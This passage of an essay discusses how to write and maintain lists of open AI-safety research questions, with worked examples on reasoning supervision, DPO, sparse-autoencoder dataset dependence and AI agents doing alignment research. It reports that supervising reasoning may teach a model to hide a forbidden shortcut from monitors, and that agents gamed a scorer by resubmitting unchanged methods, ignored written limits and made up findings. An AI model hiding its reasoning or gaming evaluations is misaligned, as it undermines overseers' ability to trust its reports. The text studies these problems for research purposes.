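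Under the test for obsolescence, the request is also still relevant. A developer who knew how evaluator errors affect training could decide whether to pay for more judgements or for more careful ones. Developers face that decision in any project that buys preference data, even if they are unfamiliar with assistance games.

### Supervising a model's reasoning

New technology can also make an old question more urgent. Question 111 in the LLM-safety survey is whether directly supervising a model's reasoning makes that reasoning more or less faithful. Reasoning is faithful if it gives the factors that caused the answer. Outcome supervision rewards the model only for a correct final answer, while process supervision also rewards it for good reasoning steps.

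Anwar and colleagues already had evidence that written reasoning can mislead. In one study they cite, a user who suggested a wrong answer could steer a model toward it, and the model then gave a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. In another, editing a model's reasoning sometimes made little difference to its answer. Anwar and colleagues also wondered whether RLHF makes the problem worse by teaching models to hide reasoning that evaluators would dislike.

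When the survey came out, people mostly got models to write out their reasoning by prompting them. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, often through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A developer of such a model has to decide whether to reward the reasoning, the answer or both. Question 111 therefore passes the test easily. The developer should supervise the reasoning if that makes it more faithful, but should leave it alone and use it to look for misbehaviour if supervision teaches the model to hide its reasons.

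There are good arguments for both possibilities. A model that has to write correct steps may come to rely on them, which would make the reasoning more faithful. But a supervisor can reward only what the model writes, so the model could learn to write steps the supervisor likes while reaching its answer some other way.

Suppose a model uses a forbidden shortcut in 30% of tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 80% of those cases, or 24% of all tasks. The developer then penalises these mentions, and the share of tasks with a mention falls to 3%. The model may now use the shortcut in only 3.75% of tasks and still mention it 80% of the time, or it may still use it in 30% of tasks and mention it only a tenth of the time. The developer can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the training reduced the model's use of the shortcut or made the model harder to monitor.

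An experiment could distinguish them by planting the shortcut, for example by adding to some prompts a hint that points to a wrong answer. Researchers would train one copy of a model on final answers and another on both answers and reasoning, then count how often each copy follows the hint and how often its output mentions doing so. The two copies should be about equally capable, because a stronger model may rely less on hints.

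A fair comparison of how much work this question and the one about assistance games have drawn would require equally thorough searches for both. A thorough search for question 111 would very probably find direct studies, since the companies that train reasoning models need the answer. Little of that work could be credited to the survey, because Casper and colleagues had already discussed process supervision in 2023 as a way to train models on multi-step problems, and developers of reasoning models would have faced the choice even if neither list existed.

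### Training without a separate reward model

Changes in training methods might have made two of the catalogue's problems obsolete. Both problems come from training a reward model and a language model together.

Errors can build up because the reward model shapes the language model, whose outputs then become the examples that people judge in the next round. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, the language model will write more of them. A style it scores too low may disappear, so evaluators never see an example that could correct the mistake.

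The other problem is when to collect new judgements. During training, the language model moves towards outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such outputs. Collecting new judgements too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the language model exploit errors in the scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Suppose a developer wants to maximise reward while penalising drift from the base model, with β as the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the ideal model gives an answer y the probability

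π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the base model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Casper and colleagues point out that this can be understood as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models, and Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

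r(A) − r(B) = β[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The Bradley-Terry model converts this difference into the chance that a person prefers A. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or about 0.69, which gives a two-thirds chance that a person prefers A. DPO adjusts the language model until these chances fit the preference data.

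DPO removes the need to train two models together, but much of the difficulty remains. A fixed set of preference data still describes outputs from an earlier model. If the developer collects new comparisons from the updated model and trains again, overrated features can still become more common. The catalogue's wording is therefore out of date, but its question about when to collect new judgements still applies.

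Training on automatically checked answers is a bigger change. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and the result is the reward. The checker isn't trained on the language model's outputs, so its errors don't grow from one round of training to the next. A model can still exploit a weak set of tests, but buying fresh preference data won't fix that.

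Many tasks have no such checker. No program can verify, for example, that a reply to a grieving user was kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes RLHF as especially useful where a definitive measure of success is difficult or impossible to define. Lambert's textbook on RLHF still covers reward models and reinforcement learning alongside DPO-like methods, which suggests that the newer techniques have not fully replaced the older ones.

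*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chatbot, is a recent example. It includes an RLHF stage to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless. The developers trained on prompts from an existing preference dataset but not on its human judgements. A ready-made reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored the new model's answers, with a penalty for length.

When the reward model is ready-made, it and the language model don't learn from each other. But the language model can still start producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, and there are no fresh human judgements to correct those scores. *Rufus-Air* tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts. This is a useful check on whether improvements carry over to new prompts, but the reward model can also give high scores there to answers that people would dislike. Casper and colleagues had warned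 that such over-optimisation is difficult to detect without human labels for the new outputs.

| Training method | Can errors build up over repeated rounds? | Does the timing of fresh human judgements matter? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with repeated feedback | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF with a ready-made reward model | Not through new preference data | Yes, if the developer is willing to collect any |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No, because there is only one round | Yes, when deciding whether to add another round |
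| DPO with new comparisons each round | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically checked answers | No, if the checker stays fixed | No |

A developer may use several of these methods on the same model, so whether a question is obsolete depends on the stage of training as well as on the company. An auditor would be wrong to dismiss a question because the model also learned from automatic checks.

### Lotteries

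Questions can also lose out because current tools suit other work better. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware, not because it is better than its rivals. Anwar and colleagues apply the idea to the values developers put into language models. Developers often say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but in practice they tend to focus on helpfulness and harmlessness because honesty costs more to evaluate.

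Anwar and colleagues describe several related lotteries. Developers may choose a method because it is convenient, such as collecting simple comparisons instead of expert demonstrations. Methods that make money sooner let a company hire more people and buy more computing power, which gives those methods a further advantage. Methods that make a model useful for many other tasks may spread for the same reason. Question 140 is partly about how much this technical lottery will influence the values models end up with.

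They don't apply the argument to the choice of research questions, but it fits some of the cases on the two lists. Poisoning an existing preference dataset is easier than paying people to judge answers under new instructions, and researchers have studied poisoning much more. RLHF was also easier to use than assistance games, because a developer can collect comparisons in bulk without predicting how a person will respond to each of the machine's actions. Automatic checking may similarly lead models to learn maths and programming more than skills that no program can grade.

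Calling this a lottery can make it sound more arbitrary than it is. Developers have little use for a method that nobody can run. When PPO failed to produce a helpful assistant even in a building game, it was reasonable to stick with RLHF for chatbots. The lottery argument is more convincing when a neglected method would be the better choice after a modest investment in tools that nobody has had a reason to build.

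The lottery explanation can also be tested. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their game so that academic laboratories could afford to use it, and they released their code and models. If inconvenience kept people away from assistance games, more studies should follow, including some by people outside the original team. If few appear after several years, either the tools for language models are still missing or inconvenience was never the main obstacle.

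## How to write and maintain a list of open questions

People who write lists of open questions can make a question easier to start on and its answer easier to recognise, though they can't change research fashions or academic hiring. Most of the obstacles on the two lists suggest something a better entry would include.

### What an entry should contain

| Part of the entry | Problem it addresses |
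|---|---|
| Defined terms | Teams study different things under the same word, such as "capability" |
| Work so far, with search terms and a date | Readers repeat a finished study, or assume that nobody has done one |
| A first experiment | Newcomers have to design a whole project before they can start |
| A measure and a threshold | Nobody can tell whether a result answers the question |
| Access and computing needed | Researchers discover too late that they need private data or a large budget |
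| Expected time | A dissertation-sized question doesn't fit a fellowship of a few months |
| Suitable skills | A psychologist overlooks a question about annotators because the list looks like computer science |
| The decision an answer would inform | People keep working on a question after it has stopped mattering |
| A review date | Nobody checks whether the entry is still accurate |

The threshold should come from the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a company would rewrite its annotator guidelines only if the new wording made evaluators at least 5 percentage points less likely to choose the longer answer. The threshold is then 5 points, and the company could decide as easily from a precise estimate of 1 point as from an estimate of 9.

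Better entries won't get every question answered, because some will still draw no papers by chance. At a day each, writing full entries for all 215 of the survey's questions would also take one person about a working year. The writers could instead prepare full entries for the 20 or 30 questions they most want answered and leave the rest as single lines.

### What researchers already know about question 107

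Question 107 in the LLM-safety survey is an example of a full entry. The question is how to reduce, or account for, the effect of the chosen dataset on interpretability results. Researchers usually look for concepts inside a model by running it on far less text than it was trained on. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that a neuron can seem to respond to different things depending on the text searched. Searching all the training data would avoid this but take computing on the scale of pretraining. Anwar and colleagues suggest starting with a small dataset and adding text that is likely to contain new concepts.

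Anyone rewriting the question should look for existing studies first, and there are several. Many of them use sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, and approximates each activation x of the model as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and only a few of the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on are nonzero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

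In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the activations of one small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile, a large public text collection, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to reconstruct it better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did.

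They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so chance could explain part of the difference. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, and in one case just 30% of features were the same.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effects of changing the seed and changing the dataset in GPT-2 small, an early open model. When only the seed changed, between 55% and 83% of features matched, depending on the size of the dictionary. When the dataset changed, 6% to 29% matched. The fewest features matched between simple children's stories and web text, and the most matched between two broad text collections.

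Results about circuits also depend on the data. Researchers measure agreement between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits scored about 0.80 on average when researchers paraphrased the prompts, and agreed less when researchers randomly resampled the same data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a method that makes circuits more stable under resampling.

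*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different prompt templates for a single task produce systematically different circuits. Perhaps paraphrasing a prompt changes it less than using a new template does. Autoencoder features may also tolerate small changes in wording better than a change of dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), five versions of a prompt template gave similar results, but features for recognising answerable questions worked inconsistently on other datasets.

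Researchers have therefore done some work on question 107. They have repeatedly measured the problem and have a partial remedy for circuits, but none of these studies tests whether mixing in a little of another dataset makes autoencoders agree more. The idea is plausible because Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding text about biological weapons produced more features on that subject.

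### Question 107 as a task

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do autoencoders for web text and for chats find more of the same features if each one's training data includes 10% of the other's? |
| Models | Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat and Gemma 2 2B, using activations from the middle layer |
| Datasets | The Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 400 million tokens for each autoencoder |
| Agreement score | The share of features with a partner in the other dictionary. Two features are partners if each is the other's closest match and their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is at least 0.7 |
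| Baselines | Agreement between seeds on the same data (S) and between the two unmixed datasets (D) |
| First experiment | On the smaller model, train two autoencoders on each dataset and check that S is higher than D |
| Full experiment | Three seeds for each of the four training sets, on both models: 24 autoencoders |
| Success | Mixing closes at least half of the gap between D and S on both models |
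| Negative result | Mixing closes less than a tenth of the gap on both models |
| Access and computing | Public models and data; perhaps 100 hours on one modern GPU |
| Time and skills | About three months for someone who has trained neural networks before |
| Decision | Whether to build one general dictionary or a separate one for each subject |
| Review | April 2027, by a named owner |

If M is the agreement between the mixed datasets, the share of the gap that mixing closes is

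(M − D) / (S − D)

Suppose S is 55% and D is 25%. If M is 42%, mixing closes 17/30 of the gap, or 57%, which is a success. If M is 27%, it closes 7%, which is a negative result. A result between the two thresholds is a partial answer. If the gap in the first experiment is less than 5 points, the researcher should report that and stop, because dividing by such a small number would make the score meaningless.

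The seed baseline is essential because without it, a reader could mistake the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for an effect of the dataset. The 10% limit rules out a half-and-half mixture, which would give both autoencoders the same training data. They would then agree as well as two seeds do, but their agreement would not solve the problem.

Mixing could also raise agreement by making both dictionaries worse. So the entry should require each autoencoder to explain nearly as much of the variation in activations on its main dataset as it would without mixing, say within one percentage point. Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders explained about 81% on their own data.

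*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that negative results are most informative when researchers state their search procedure and measures precisely. A negative result here would show that a 10% mixture isn't enough for dictionaries of this size. Much larger dictionaries or extra training on a new subject, both of which Kissane and colleagues suggest, might still work.

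The rewrite omits much of the original question. It leaves out circuits and most other interpretability methods, and it tests only one remedy on two small models. It also drops Anwar and colleagues' idea of growing a dataset step by step, and the half of their question about allowing for the problem instead of reducing it. Two dictionaries could agree and both be misleading. The one-half threshold is a judgement that the owner should settle with people who build such dictionaries. One student could finish this task in a few months, but the original question would still be open.

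### Formats already in use

Medicine has a standard format for research recommendations. Brown, Brunnhuber and colleagues proposed it in the *BMJ* in 2006 and called it EPICOT, for evidence, population, intervention, comparison, outcome and time stamp. The RLHF catalogue's question about annotator instructions fits it easily:

- **Evidence:** a few searches found no randomised study with chatbot answers.
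- **Population:** paid evaluators who compare chatbot answers.
- **Intervention:** instructions to ignore length.
- **Comparison:** the same instructions without that sentence.
- **Outcome:** how often evaluators choose the longer answer.
- **Time stamp:** October 2026.

The format suits questions about whether one thing works better than another. It's little help with question 17, on when two tasks use the same capability, because that question has no intervention to compare.

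Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" for people who wanted to start working on a problem right away. He published it as a series of posts beginning in December 2022, graded the problems by difficulty, and added background reading and practical advice. A shared spreadsheet let people put their names beside a problem and link to existing work.

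The Singapore Consensus (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI researchers, is much more general. It groups research priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. This can help a government decide which areas to fund, but a student would still have to find a project within one of them.

| Format | What it does well | What a reader usually still needs |
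|---|---|---|
| EPICOT | States the comparison, the outcome and the date | A threshold, the cost and an owner |
| Nanda's list | Helps newcomers choose a problem and find collaborators | A threshold and the decision an answer would inform |
| Singapore Consensus | Shows which areas many experts consider important | A specific question and a first experiment |
| Problem statements in grant calls | Offer money, a deadline and sometimes computing | A public record of what happened to each problem |
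| The LLM-safety survey | Links each numbered question to a detailed discussion | A measure, the cost and a current status |

A brief search found no study of whether any of these formats changes how much follow-up work a list gets. Comparing the lists wouldn't show this, because they also differ in subject, audience and age. Nanda's readers, for example, had already chosen to read about interpretability.

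Anyone writing a new list could test whether full entries draw more follow-up work than single lines. They would draft 200 questions, choose 100 at random to receive full entries, and publish the other 100 as single lines. Two years later, people who hadn't seen the full entries would search for studies of all 200 questions, using the original wording. Searchers who had seen the full entries might find more studies of those questions only because the added detail made answers easier to recognise. If full entries raised the share of questions with follow-up work from 40% to 60%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

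### Keeping a list up to date

A list starts to go out of date as soon as its writers publish it. Question 115 in the survey is how to standardise tests of jailbreaks, and in 2024 Anwar and colleagues wrote that no standard tests existed. Two years later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) refers to HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. Question 115 may not be fully answered, but a student who relied on the original text would get a false impression of the field.

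Each list needs a named owner, such as a paid researcher or an institute. Reviewing 215 questions once a year, at half an hour each, would take about three weeks. The owner should accept corrections from outsiders, particularly on questions that the list's writers have studied.

Each question's status should record what somebody checked and when. "No direct study found, October 2026, using these search terms" is more useful than "open", which caused confusion with the Erdős problems. Question 127, on which training stage is most vulnerable to poisoning, would be "partly answered", with links to the studies that compare some of the stages and a note that none compares all three. If someone is already working on a question, the list should give a date after which their claim lapses, so that an abandoned project doesn't keep others away.

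Owners should also merge questions that overlap. Question 60 is partly about preventing AI agents from colluding, and question 61 is about training them not to, which is one way to prevent it. A merged entry could keep detection and training as separate parts, each with its own status.

When an owner retires a question, the entry should stay online, with the reason for retiring it and the circumstances in which it would matter again. Every question also needs a permanent identifier. Question 17 in the journal version of Anwar and colleagues' survey is the sixteenth on their project page, so a citation by number can lead a reader to the wrong question.

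### When the readers are AI agents

Researchers have begun to give alignment problems to AI agents. Agents don't have careers that depend on publishing, so career incentives matter less, although they still affect the people who choose what the agents work on. Agents also cost less, with Chen and colleagues paying about $4 an hour to run each agent, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers.

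Their study, most of it done at Anthropic, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier attempts, propose a training method and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks.

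For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would get 0.5. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that got 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would therefore get 0 overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

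For every failure, the leading method improved on the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team chose for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

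Starting from a researcher's idea didn't improve the agents' results, so in a list written for agents, supplying a good measure may matter more than suggesting an approach. Information about other work seemed to help. In a test on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the initial literature review and from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents couldn't read one another's results, though each figure comes from a single run. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so an entry should include several measures and keep one hidden from the agents.

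It should also limit how often an agent can submit the same method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Agents can converge on familiar approaches even without careers to protect. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from the existing literature. Agents produced more novel methods when the team required novelty, but in wider tests the new method did much better on one failure and worse on another.

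AI agents have done much less well on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the language model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

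They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging their GPUs and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. After a few failed attempts, one concluded that no good detector was possible, which its human reviewer called "a huge leap".

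Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model doesn't explain the difference. But their standards were very different. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve a score and could try again about every half hour, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The second study is also small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of its leaders had publicly doubted that AI research would soon accelerate on its own, which they disclosed. Another run with a different company's model had similar problems.

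Agents need clear criteria for negative results at least as much as students do. An entry could require a minimum sample size before an agent abandons an idea, and a person's approval before it claims something is impossible. Software should enforce such rules where it can. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored written limits on length and exploration time, whereas the scoring program in Anthropic's study rejected any method whose code hadn't passed a check.

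Access matters as much for agents as for people. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders can't repeat this because they don't have the early version. They may not have the best agent either, since Anthropic had deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest system.

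Agents could also help to maintain a list by searching for follow-up work. This is similar to reviewing literature, and the agents' literature reviews impressed both authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Someone would have to check the results, because the agents' assistants made up or misreported findings five times in that study, although the main agents caught all five errors.

### What precise tasks leave out

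The strongest reason not to turn every question into a task is that choosing a precise measure can settle a conceptual question too early. In the rewritten question 107, disagreement between dictionaries counts as a fault. Paulo and Belrose suggest seeing a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. If they're right, two dictionaries can disagree and both be useful, and researchers could spend years raising the agreement score without understanding models any better.

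Cheap AI agents make it more likely that questions that still need a definition will be neglected. If hundreds of agent attempts at a measurable task cost less than a month of a researcher's time, such tasks will attract far more work than undefined questions, and the field might answer only its easiest questions well.

Giving agents the conceptual questions as well carries a different risk. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe that a model was safe. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

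A vague entry can also lead to good work, as it did for Lang and colleagues. A list can help researchers supply the missing definitions, even if it doesn't include them.

Lists should therefore have two types of entry. A **task** has a measure, a threshold and the other parts of a full entry. A **problem to define** has the competing definitions, some test cases and an explanation of why the choice between definitions matters. For question 17, the test cases could include adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers described in a story, as well as a pair that a good definition should separate, such as addition and translation.

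Progress on an open question that calls for a definition needs its own standard. Two teams could separately apply a proposed definition to 20 pairs of tasks and compare their answers. If they agree on 18 pairs and would have agreed on 10 by chance, they have reached 8 of the 10 possible agreements beyond chance, or 80%. That would show that people can use the definition consistently, but someone would still have to argue that it picks out what evaluators care about.

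Once a definition passes, the owner can write tasks that use it. The owner should move a task back if researchers find that its measure depends on a doubtful idea. Question 107 could have both types of entry. The broader problem to define would be how to tell whether an interpretability result describes the model or the dataset, and the experiment on mixed datasets would be a task under it.
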